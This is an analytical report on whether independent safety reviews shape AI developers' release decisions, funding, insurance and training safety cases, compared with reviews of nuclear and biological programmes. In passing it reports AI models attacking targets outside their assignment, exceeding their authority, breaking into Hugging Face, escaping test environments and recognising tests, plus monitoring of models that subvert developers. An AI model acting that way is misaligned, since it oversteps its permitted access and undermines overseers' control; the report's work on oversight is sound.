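On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, had sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment in simulated tests. OpenAI had already released the model and is not known to have made any public change to it in response.

The institute tested the model without the filters that protect the public version, so OpenAI could have accepted every result and still considered the product safe enough. The institute also needed OpenAI's cooperation to test an unreleased model in this way and may have shared its results before the launch, in which case the results could have contributed to the limits on Astra's cyber features. Or OpenAI may have decided that the finding did not matter much. Only the correspondence between OpenAI and the institute would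 show which explanation is true.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model exceeded its authority, a fault similar to the one the institute had found in its predecessor. The company credits its own tests, and a report about the older model may have played no part in the decision. But outside findings can influence later models by showing developers what to test for, and this influence would be very hard to trace.

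The AI Security Institute does not claim the power to stop a release. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wants to contribute to voluntary standards. METR's adverse opinion on Anthropic's automated-research argument, described earlier, did not take the models off sale either.

Outside testers often have too little time to influence a launch. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed on five business days with Astra and got four, even after it had narrowed its assessment. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports these figures. In the same piece, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research says outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days'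 notice before a release.

Outside tests may come too late to affect internal deployment. The Future of Life Institute reports that outsiders finished testing GPT-5 only after OpenAI had deployed it widely among its own staff. They had at most two to three weeks of continuous access, and nothing they found could have affected the decision to start using the model internally. xAI, by contrast, told the institute that its outside evaluators, whom it did not name, had more than five weeks and did their testing before broad internal use. That schedule would at least allow findings to affect internal deployment.

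### Safety cases as a condition for training

Since September 2026, OpenAI has been trying to make its staff argue that a training run is safe before the run continues. It first made this effort public in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, where it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

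Under the guidelines, the safety case covers how training shapes the model's aims, how the company contains the model and how it monitors what the model does. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's account for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. A member of another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case, independently estimates the risk and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on that case. Training also stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.

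When every reviewer has a veto, the most cautious one decides whether a run goes ahead. Suppose each of three executives has a 30% chance of vetoing a risky run. If they judged independently, the chance of at least one veto would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If they always agreed, it would be 30%. Executives who read the same documents and answer to the same chief executive are probably closer to agreement than to independence. An outsider with a veto would add more protection than a fourth executive, because the outsider's mistakes and incentives would differ more from theirs.

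No outsider is known to have such a veto. The guidelines open the safety cases to internal oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, and give auditors enough access to check the claims, but it is unclear whether the auditors must be external. By 18 November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI wrote that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting judgements and that the committee may oversee them.

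The committee is the closest thing to an independent check with real power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says the committee supposedly has an effective right to approve the company's actions, including the right to halt a release. The campaign considers the July break-in the most significant test of that arrangement so far. OpenAI's August account of its pauses does not mention the committee, so it is unclear whether the committee ordered the pauses, approved them or was only told about them.

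Outsiders now examine some of the same questions. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four organisations whose work it describes as "complementing our safety cases". Apollo Research has a team of six in the company for four months. It will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, whether models do so under strong tests or have tried to during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

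These are close to the claims a training safety case has to make, so the assessors could find that one of those claims is false. They would still only be advising the company, because its executives hold the vetoes. Four months is also long compared with the time between recent releases. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

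Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against a stricter scheme than OpenAI's, in which a company must halt development if third-party auditors find its safety case unconvincing. He objects that deployment is only one source of danger, since thieves could steal a company's research insights even if it never released a dangerous model. He also thinks nobody knows how to show that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement under heavy commercial pressure and would approve dangerous models.

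OpenAI's models did their worst damage in 2026 during tests inside the company, which supports part of his first objection. OpenAI's requirement for an argument before training addresses that problem better than a check at release would, but it does nothing about stolen insights. His second objection is harder to answer. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet write safety cases of the quality it wants, and a veto is useful only if its holder can tell a good argument from a bad one.

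OpenAI's definition of a warning also has gaps. thezvi wants the company to treat any attempt by a model to misbehave as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. Otherwise a model could try to escape many times before anyone investigated why. He calls the guidelines far better than current practice, but does not think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

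### Decisions that leave no public trace

The twelve cases are only those that someone announced or could not hide. The table would leave out a case if an outside tester privately advised a developer to delay a model and the developer either ignored the advice or followed it but blamed a shortage of computing power. Outsiders who tested GPT-5 before release needed OpenAI's approval to publish their findings from that period, and OpenAI had the final say over what went into its system card.

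Selective publication probably makes outside testing look more effective than it is. Suppose testers privately advise against 20 releases, and developers fix the problem in 10 cases and ignore it in the other 10. If developers publish only criticism they have already answered, readers will see up to 10 successes and no failures. Apollo's advice about Opus 4 fits this pattern. Anthropic could more easily publish it because it had changed the model before launch and could say that the worst problems were gone. A warning about the final version would have been much more awkward to publish alongside the release announcement.

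Changes to safeguards are likely to be the most undercounted effect of outside work, because they take little effort, happen often and are easy to keep private. When a tester reports a hole in a filter and an engineer closes it the same afternoon, neither has much reason to write about it, and describing the hole might help attackers. The government institutes have probably caused more repairs than the few that companies have described.

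Models that were never publicly named are even harder to count. A company may drop a model because a reviewer raised doubts, the model scored poorly or a better one was ready, and outsiders may never learn that it existed. The public heard about the model OpenAI pulled back in July partly because it had posted its own test results online.

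## Whether investors, donors and insurers act on safety findings

We found no public record of an investor, lender, donor or insurer refusing money to an AI developer, paying less or attaching conditions because of an independent safety review. We searched the documents for Anthropic's share offering in autumn 2026, what investors and analysts said about it, and reporting on AI insurance. We did not search OpenAI's private funding rounds, loan agreements, grant terms or government contracts, which could include such a case.

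Anthropic's initial public offering (its first sale of shares to the public) is still a good case for examining whether investors act on safety findings. It was the largest on record, and it came two weeks after METR found that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its automated-research threshold.

### A record share sale two weeks after an adverse review

A private funding round in May 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported that by late September the expected valuation had doubled to about $2 trillion, after a summer in which AI agents had repeatedly broken out of test environments.

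| 2026 | Safety finding or incident | Funding event |
|---|---|---|
| May | METR finds Anthropic's argument about automated research inadequately supported | Private round values Anthropic at $965 billion |
| June | US government suspends public access to Fable 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI file confidentially for share offerings |
| July to August | OpenAI models break into Hugging Face; Anthropic raises its rating of misalignment risk | – |
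| Late September | OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Reports put Anthropic's expected valuation at about $2 trillion; Altman signals that OpenAI will not go ahead with its listing |
| October | METR researchers review Anthropic's misalignment argument | Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic to about $1.5 trillion |
| 5 to 10 November | METR publishes its findings on automated research; Anthropic then says it has met the threshold | Anthropic offers shares at $70 to $78 |
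| 18 to 19 November | – | Anthropic sells shares at $83; they close their first day at $97.17 |

The one large fall in the table came in October, when some current and prospective investors cut their valuation of Anthropic by about $500 billion within a week. They did so after Anthropic disclosed financial details at an investor event, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). Investors were also becoming more cautious about AI companies in general.

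METR's findings had no such visible effect. Investors could easily have heard of them, since ETV Bharat connected them to the coming share sale the day after they appeared. Anthropic then priced its shares above the range it had set and sold about 980 million instead of the planned 825 million, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A private placement with AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC brought the total raised to $107.3 billion.

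At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which counts shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. Investors had valued it at roughly the same amount before METR published its report. But nobody could trade the shares until 19 November, so there are no share prices from the days before and after the report to compare. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, written before METR published, estimated from prediction markets that weak third-quarter growth had lowered Anthropic's value by about 4%. A similar estimate for METR's report would be more informative than the final share price.

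OpenAI's planned IPO is the closest example of safety concerns delaying funding. The company filed in June, but Altman later signalled that it would not go ahead amid mounting safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI made that decision itself, and no investor is known to have demanded it. Executives also have ordinary reasons to postpone a listing, such as a falling market for AI shares.

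### Why the money does not prove that investors ignored the findings

METR's report may have been good news for shareholders. The faster pace of research would alarm someone worried about losing control of AI, but an investor could reasonably expect it to bring better products and more revenue. If the report made some investors more worried and others more hopeful, the share price could have stayed the same even though everyone had read the report carefully.

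Investors may also have already accounted for much of the risk. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its public filing to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had devoted about 38 pages to them. In an earlier draft, Anthropic admitted that models' awareness of being tested was "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Wang and Soni's *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). METR had made much the same criticism twice, and an investor who had read the draft would have learned little from hearing it again.

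Individual investors could also have declined to buy Anthropic's shares without anyone noticing. Orders came to about six times the number of shares available, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). If half of those orders had been withdrawn over safety, the rest would still have covered the offering three times. The price might have been a little lower, but only the banks running the sale would have known why. A single funder's refusal matters much more to a developer with few other funders.

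The worst outcomes hardly affect what a rational investor will pay. thezvi points out that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds perform identically. If a reviewer persuaded investors that extinction was slightly more likely, they would still have little financial reason to choose one AI company over another, or a bond over a share. They would have more reason to care about a smaller disaster that led to lawsuits or a ban. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research said similarly in the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question for investors was whether "model misbehavior" would stop the company from growing.

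Investors who did care about a review would have little say over Anthropic's response. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's business partners mainly hold non-voting shares, and they have other interests in its growth. For example, Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, and Google and Amazon each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion.

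Founder control is also an obstacle for shareholders who want faster releases. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident in its systems and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Founder control makes that promise easier to keep, but it also means that outside shareholders could not force the founders to keep it.

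### What a company must tell its investors

A review can reach investors through the prospectus, because a company selling shares to the public must disclose the risks that matter to buyers. This probably happened in November, when METR's report seems to have hastened Anthropic's announcement to investors that it had met the automated-research threshold.

Disclosure informs investors but does not require the company to be safe. The first page of Anthropic's prospectus warns that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has neither approved the shares nor vouched for the document's accuracy. The risks it describes are mainly to the business. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that even another company's safety incident could lead to a public backlash and harsh regulation. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing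 spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus.

Comparing successive drafts of a prospectus could show whether reviews change what investors learn. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* compares Anthropic's first confidential draft with its public filing and looks for the kinds of revisions companies make after SEC questions. The notable gaps and changes it describes are financial, such as a table of contractual obligations that stayed blank through five confidential amendments. The same method could show whether warnings in the risk section were added or became more specific after an outside review.

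### Loans that penalise delay

Lenders have a stronger tool than shareholders because a loan agreement can include covenants, which are promises that bind the borrower until it repays the loan. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can usually demand early repayment or renegotiate the terms. A covenant could require a favourable independent review before each major release, or forbid the borrower from deploying a model after an adverse review. No AI developer is publicly known to have agreed to such a covenant.

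Anthropic's existing debts may discourage caution. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that slower growth could increase the risk of default, because the company's computing costs are largely fixed while its revenue depends on how much customers use its models. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic also told investors that new models drive usage and revenue. Together, these statements imply that delaying a release after an adverse review could make it harder for the company to meet its loan terms.

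That pressure was not yet severe in autumn 2026. At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice the $69.8 billion due on its purchases and leases over the following 12 months, so it could have afforded a delay of some months. But its commitments totalled almost $900 billion, so it would matter greatly in later years if a lender or investor refused to provide more money.

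### Insurers who exclude instead of inspecting

An insurer could charge more after an adverse review, or refuse to cover a model until the developer fixed the problem. The developer would then bear more of the expected loss, which made it heed a strong reviewer in the earlier worked example.

Insurance may not be available for the worst risks, leaving insurers no premium to set. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The company also thinks it may be unable to get cover for some smaller liabilities on reasonable terms. Insurance has already failed to cover the full cost of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI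 disaster could be too big*, adds that the cost of insuring its directors and officers is rising, though safety reviews may not be the reason.

Insurers have mainly responded to AI by excluding it from coverage. A review of state filings found that by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. These exclusions apply to the whole technology, so a company loses cover even if the model it uses has been carefully reviewed, which gives developers no reason to seek a good review.

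Policies written specifically for AI are more selective. Some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and insurers offering these could easily ask for an independent review of that model. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. These might cover no frontier model, since Anthropic concedes that developers cannot fully control what their models do.

The market for AI insurance may develop as cyber insurance did. Ordinary policies once covered hacking by default because insurers had not thought to exclude it. Insurers then added exclusions and eventually sold separate policies for hacking. According to National Law Review, AI insurance is already following the same path.

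Even then, the premiums might be too small to influence a large developer. If Anthropic could buy $1 billion of cover for 2% a year and an adverse review doubled the price, the extra $20 million would equal less than three hours of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Premiums would matter far more if the policy covered catastrophic losses, but insurers may be unable to provide that cover.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that better safety documentation would already benefit developers by lowering their legal liability and making insurance and finance easier to get. They cite research by Decker and Rauhut with judges, attorneys and insurers in the nuclear industry. That research is evidence about what such people value in a well-governed company, but it does not measure how much an AI company would save on premiums or interest. Nuclear operators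 also work under licences and special liability rules that AI developers do not have.

Kierans and colleagues also suggest certifying developers and limiting the liability of those that pass, loosely following the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps nuclear operators' liability for an accident. A developer that failed would face much larger potential losses, so its funders would have good reason to read the result. But a cap shifts part of the loss from the developer to the public, which makes the developer more willing to deploy a model that may be unsafe. The scheme would therefore need a certifier who was very good at catching unsafe systems.

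### Customers and donors

Large customers might have more influence than most investors. The Los Angeles Times reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and had no long-term contracts with the company. If either had required a favourable review before renewing, refusing would have been expensive for Anthropic.

Governments could do the same through their purchasing rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that they require audits when they buy frontier AI, with the strictest rules for health and defence, and that they require their AI suppliers to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. These were proposals as of January 2026. A purchasing rule would still let a developer sell an unaudited model to other customers, so its effect would depend on how much the government bought.

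A donor can pay a grant in stages and make each payment depend on a review. This gives the reviewer influence over a laboratory that needs the next instalment. Staged grants, like almost any donation, would have little effect on a company with as much cash as Anthropic. They are more promising for small developers and publicly funded research.

### Auditors who warn that a company may fail

The best evidence on how funders respond to an independent warning comes from financial auditing. An auditor with substantial doubt that a company can stay in business for about another year must say so in its report on the accounts. This is called a going-concern opinion. Like an adverse safety review, it comes from outsiders who have seen private records but cannot shut the company down.

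In *Investor Reaction to Going Concern Audit Reports*, Menon and Williams (2010) found that shares in US companies fell more than the wider market's movements would have predicted when a going concern opinion became public. The fall was larger when the auditor mentioned trouble raising money, or when the opinion itself put the company in breach of a loan covenant.

Companies that receive these opinions are usually already in trouble and often publish other bad news at the same time, so the whole fall in price cannot be attributed to the opinion. The larger reaction to breached covenants suggests that investors care about what the opinion allows lenders to do, as well as what it reveals about the company.

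*The Information Role of Audit Opinions in Debt Contracting* (Chen, He, Ma and Stice, 2016) examines bank loans to US companies with modified audit opinions, a wider category that also includes milder remarks, such as a note that the company has changed its accounting methods. Loans made after a modified opinion had interest rates about 0.17 percentage points higher, which costs an extra $170,000 a year on a $100 million loan. The loans were also smaller and more likely to require collateral.

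Lenders also relied less on covenants tied to financial ratios and more on general restrictions on what the borrower could do. This makes sense if the opinion had made them trust the accounts less. A lender might respond to a doubtful safety case in a similar way, by relying less on the developer's own test results and more on restrictions that are easy to check, such as a limit on who can use a model.

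Several of the reasons lenders respond to auditors do not yet apply to reviewers of AI. A going-concern opinion bears on the lender's own risk of losing money, while METR's reviews mainly address harm to the public. Listed companies must have their accounts audited every year and publish the result. Auditors use standard wording, so lenders can refer to it in loan agreements in advance. Lenders can also look up what happened to thousands of earlier borrowers. Reviewers of AI have assessed only a handful of safety cases, with different methods and levels of access, so a lender could not tell from that record how often a criticised model goes on to cause a loss.

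Investors cannot check the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Financial auditors also keep much of their evidence private, but investors can rely on common standards, on regulators who inspect auditors' work and on the threat of lawsuits.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, researchers can measure how investors respond to its next adverse review, but they may need a large reaction or many reviews to detect an effect. On the first day of trading, the price fell 13% from open to close, so a 1% response to a review would be easy to miss, even though it would change the company's market value by more than $12 billion.

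### Would credible audits make investors more confident?

*Frontier AI Auditing* lists "more confident investment" among the benefits of rigorous outside checks. Several of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain business from such checks. The claim is still plausible, because buyers generally pay more for something a trustworthy expert has inspected.

Audits can increase or reduce investment. Suppose one developer is worth 80 to investors and another is worth 20, but investors cannot tell which is which, so they value each at 50. If each developer needs an investment of 60, neither gets funded, and a reliable audit lets investors fund the one worth 80. If each needs only 40, investors already fund both, and the audit leads them to drop the one worth 20.

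The largest AI developers in 2026 look more like the second case. Investors ordered far more Anthropic shares than they could buy, even though the company had not had a full independent audit of the kind *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes, so the lack of one was not keeping much share buyers' money away. The claim is more convincing for insurers, who are turning down AI risks partly because they cannot assess them, and for customers such as hospitals that might avoid the technology without audits.

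The claim also depends on investors using the results. PitchBook (2026), which provides data and analysis to investors, scored Anthropic on several factors before the prospectus became public. Its score for governance had the widest range, from 5.5 to 8.5, depending on what the prospectus revealed about founder control and the status of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Investors evidently care who controls the company. An auditor who wanted them to care about the company's safety cases too would have to show how a bad one could lose them money.

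## Independent reviews of funded nuclear, biological, military and space programmes

Governments have asked outsiders to check risky projects since the 1950s, and most of those projects have long since opened, failed or run out of money. Reviewers' objections can therefore be compared with what happened years later, which is rarely possible yet for AI models. No safety objection led to the cancellation of any of the seven programmes below. Reviews did delay some projects and change their designs, mainly where Congress, a court or a licensing body could withhold money or permission.

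| Programme | Reviewer's power | Objection | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi 1 reactor, Michigan | Advice to the licensing body | Safety not shown (1956) | Permit granted, plant built |
| Animal disease laboratory, Kansas | Congress froze construction money until the review ended | Risk underestimated (2010 and 2012) | Design and risk estimate revised, laboratory built |
| High-containment laboratory, Boston | Advice that courts and regulators could use | Risk assessment not credible (2007) | Building finished, most dangerous research delayed about ten years |
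| Waste treatment plant, Hanford | Advice that required a public reply | Waste might not mix safely (2010) | Work halted on part of the plant |
| Sergeant York gun | Test results for the defence secretary | Poor performance (1985) | Cancelled |
| Mars Sample Return | Advice to NASA | Unrealistic cost and schedule (2023) | Delayed, later lost its funding |
| Nimrod aircraft | Advice to the defence ministry | None before the crash | Kept flying; 14 people died in 2006 |

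### Fermi 1 and the missing proof

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor called Fermi 1 on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit and 30 from the centre of Toledo. It was to be a new kind of reactor, a breeder, which produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. *Fermi 1 breeder reactor booklet from 1960* (What Is Nuclear, 2024) describes a booklet in which the sponsors predicted that demand for power would quadruple by 1980 and that atomic fuel could meet it. On safety, they claimed that they could settle the open technical questions before they finished the plant and asked for a licence to run it.

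The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and licensed nuclear power, made the final decision on permits. It took advice from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts established in 1953. The committee could not block a permit, but it had a lot of influence because the Commission had only recently set up its own safety staff, according to the official history in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Insuring Against Catastrophe*.

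The committee worried about how the reactor would behave as it heated up. Heat slows the chain reaction in a stable reactor, but it sometimes sped up the reaction in EBR-I, a small experimental breeder in Idaho. On 29 November 1955, scientists studying EBR-I ran it with much less coolant than usual. They meant to shut it down quickly, but the operator misunderstood and used a slower mechanism. Within two seconds, part of the core had melted. Later analysis pointed to fuel rods that bent in the heat, but in June 1956 the committee still did not think the cause was clearly established.

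The committee reported on 6 June 1956. It knew of nothing to show that Fermi 1 would be unsafe at the site, but it found "insufficient information available at this time" to assure the Commission that the reactor would not endanger the public. The committee found that the sponsors had not proved their case, much as METR did when it objected to Anthropic's argument about automated research. It wanted a clear demonstration that heat could not speed up the reaction as it had in EBR-I, and evidence that the containment building would hold if the core melted. It doubted that even a larger research programme would supply all this on the company's schedule. EBR-II, a bigger government breeder, was the closest thing to a prototype, but its builders did not expect to run it until 1959.

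Harvey Brooks, a Harvard engineer who led the committee's work on the project, told the Commission's staff two weeks later that the letter was a compromise. He was about 95% confident that the proposed experiments would provide enough assurance, while some colleagues were only 50% sure. Brooks thought the committee should judge the hazard as cautiously as possible and leave the Commission to decide what probability of an accident it would accept, which is the cut-off in the decision theory described earlier.

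The sponsors had been planning for approval all along. More than a month before the committee met, they set the ground-breaking for 8 August, and in mid-June Cisler sent out invitations. On 28 June, before the Commission had approved the reactor, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional subcommittee that he would attend the ceremony and that the company had already spent $8 million. He was eager to answer a complaint that the nuclear programme was too slow.

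The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the committee's conclusions to the same subcommittee, which had cut a $55 million request for research to $15 million. Murray argued that solving the problems the reviewers had found would take the full $55 million. An adverse review can therefore become an argument for more funding, because producing the missing evidence costs money.

Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy then asked for the whole letter, and the Commission's officials resisted. Kenneth Fields, the general manager, thought releasing it would damage the Commission's ability to regulate. Harold Price, who ran the licensing division, said his staff and the advisory committee usually argued until both were satisfied, so a single letter could mislead. Willard Libby, a commissioner, worried that disclosure would cause trouble whenever the Commission decided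 against its advisers. The Commission sent the letter on 13 July and asked the Joint Committee to keep it confidential, but the Joint Committee sent it back.

On 4 August 1956 the Commission granted a construction permit without a public hearing. The permit allowed the company to operate the reactor only after a final report had given reasonable assurance that it would not endanger the public. The Commission used the same two-step procedure for all nine experimental power reactors that it had allowed companies to start building by 1961. The committee's letter therefore had no clear effect on either the decision to grant the permit or its terms.

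### Five years in court and a meltdown

Three labour unions challenged the permit, and after long hearings the Commission upheld it twice. An appeals court overturned it in June 1960 because the Commission had not made a definite finding that the reactor would be safe. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court restored the permit a year later in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice Brennan wrote that Congress had intended separate decisions on building and operating the reactor, and that the Commission could wait until the second to make the definite finding. The company was building at its own risk and might never get a licence to operate.

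Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, did not believe the Commission could make the second decision freely. Once a company has spent millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant. Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same worry in 1954. The majority replied that the law forbade the Commission to consider the money already spent, and that the Court could not assume the Commission would break the law. Douglas's argument applies just as well to a review done after a developer has paid to train a frontier model.

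The dispute changed later reviews more than it changed Fermi 1. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress established the committee in law and required it to publish its reports on licence applications. The Commission could still reject the committee's advice, but it could no longer do so in private. By November the committee was reporting under the amended law. One such report, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957), concerns a test reactor near Sandusky, Ohio.

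The same act that made it easier for outsiders to see the reviewers' objections also protected sponsors from much of the cost of ignoring them. It limited the industry's liability and promised up to $500 million of government money for accident victims. The Commission had estimated that a plant with Fermi 1's electrical output could cause $130 million to $600 million of property damage if all its radioactive material escaped. Private insurers were offering about $60 million of cover. Congressman Chet Holifield, who opposed the bill in 1956, took the insurers' caution as evidence of the danger. He feared that companies would take undue risks with public safety if the government paid for accidents.

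By October 1962, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had withdrawn its earlier reservations and endorsed operation at up to one megawatt of heat, 0.5% of the planned full power (*Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)*, 1962). By then, engineers in Britain and the Soviet Union had run fast reactors, EBR-I had run with two more cores, and new data had answered the earlier questions about heat and containment. The sponsors had been right that the evidence would arrive, but it came about three years later than they had hoped.

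On 5 October 1966, some of the fuel in the Fermi 1 reactor melted after a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of coolant to part of the core. Nobody was hurt, and the containment kept the radioactivity from reaching the public. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) reviewed the preparations of the reactor's operator for a restart. The reactor ran again from 1970, but never for long at high power, and closed permanently in 1972.

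The meltdown is a poor test of the 1956 letter, because the problem that had most worried the committee did not cause it and the committee had dropped its objections four years before the meltdown. Brooks had come closer in a separate letter of June 1956. He wrote that new technology always brings surprises, many of them from apparently trivial details, and he wanted a prototype for that reason. But a prototype would have revealed this fault only if it had contained the same zirconium part, which the engineers had added late in the project as an extra safety measure.

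### Congress withholds the money in Kansas

The Department of Homeland Security wanted to replace an ageing laboratory on Plum Island, off the coast of New York, with the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas. Scientists at the Kansas facility would study foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads rapidly among cattle and pigs. The department claimed that modern containment made this work safe on the mainland, even in a major cattle-farming region.

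The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, had criticised the department's evidence, and Congress responded by freezing the construction money. According to the National Academies, the department had to assess the risks at the site and then submit its assessment to the National Research Council, the academies' advisory arm, for independent evaluation. The council had no veto, but Congress had made its evaluation a condition of spending.

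The department's first assessment implied about a 70% chance that the virus would escape and infect animals outside the laboratory within 50 years. If the risk was the same every year, that is about 2.4% a year, or one escape in 42 years. In *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010), the National Research Council's reviewers thought the true risk might be higher, because the department had left out the daily cleaning of large animal rooms, the site's closeness to the state university's veterinary clinics and football stadium, and the staff who would move between the university's buildings.

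Congress then told the department to redo the assessment, ordered a second review and froze the money again. The department developed the design further, including stronger protection against tornadoes, and in 2012 estimated the chance of an escape at about 0.11% over 50 years, or one escape in about 45,000 years. That yearly risk was roughly a thousand times lower than it had previously estimated.

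The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) called the new assessment a substantial improvement and praised its quantitative methods, but did not accept its result. It said the department had been too optimistic about human error, had underestimated how much infectious material could escape, and had treated events as independent when one could make another more likely.

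Wrongly assuming that failures are independent can make a risk look much smaller than it is. Suppose an escape requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails once in a hundred uses. If the failures are independent, an escape happens once in a million uses. If one tired technician causes all three, it can happen once in a hundred. A sponsor that needs a lower estimate can improve the building or change an assumption, and the department seems to have done both here.

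Congress had required a second review but not that the reviewers be satisfied, so their criticism did not keep the money frozen. The department began building the main laboratory in 2015 and opened it in 2023. A few years without an escape would tell us little about which estimate was more accurate. Even if the chance of an escape over 50 years were 70%, a laboratory working with the virus from its first day would have about a 93% chance of getting through its first three years without one.

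The reviews still achieved more than the Fermi letter did. They exposed serious omissions, led the department to do a much better analysis and kept the money frozen until it had done so. They may also have led to a safer building, although the department would have developed the design further anyway. However, both reviews covered only accidents, not the deliberate theft or release of a pathogen.

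Boston University's high-containment laboratory waited longer, although its reviewers could not freeze construction money. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which was paying for much of the building, claimed that a laboratory for the most dangerous viruses would be no riskier in a crowded part of Boston than in the suburbs or the countryside. In November 2007 a National Research Council committee advising the state of Massachusetts judged the NIH's draft risk assessment "not sound and credible". A month later the state's highest court also found the state's environmental review inadequate.

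The university finished the building in 2008 but did not receive its last approval for the highest-risk research until December 2017. By then the institutes had written a new risk assessment, and courts, federal officials and the city's health commission had examined the project. The 2007 reviewers could not have caused this delay alone. Their criticism mattered because opponents could use it in court and because the university still needed permission from people who had read it. In Kansas, by contrast, the main obstacle disappeared when the second review ended.

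### An acceptance that the reviewers rejected

At Hanford, in Washington state, decades of nuclear weapons production left radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks. The Department of Energy hired Bechtel to build a plant that would turn the waste into glass. Devices called pulse jet mixers would repeatedly suck liquid out of a vessel and blow it back in to keep the solids moving. The mixers have no moving parts that could need repair, which matters because some of the vessels would be too radioactive for anyone to enter. The department and Bechtel maintained that the mixers would work.

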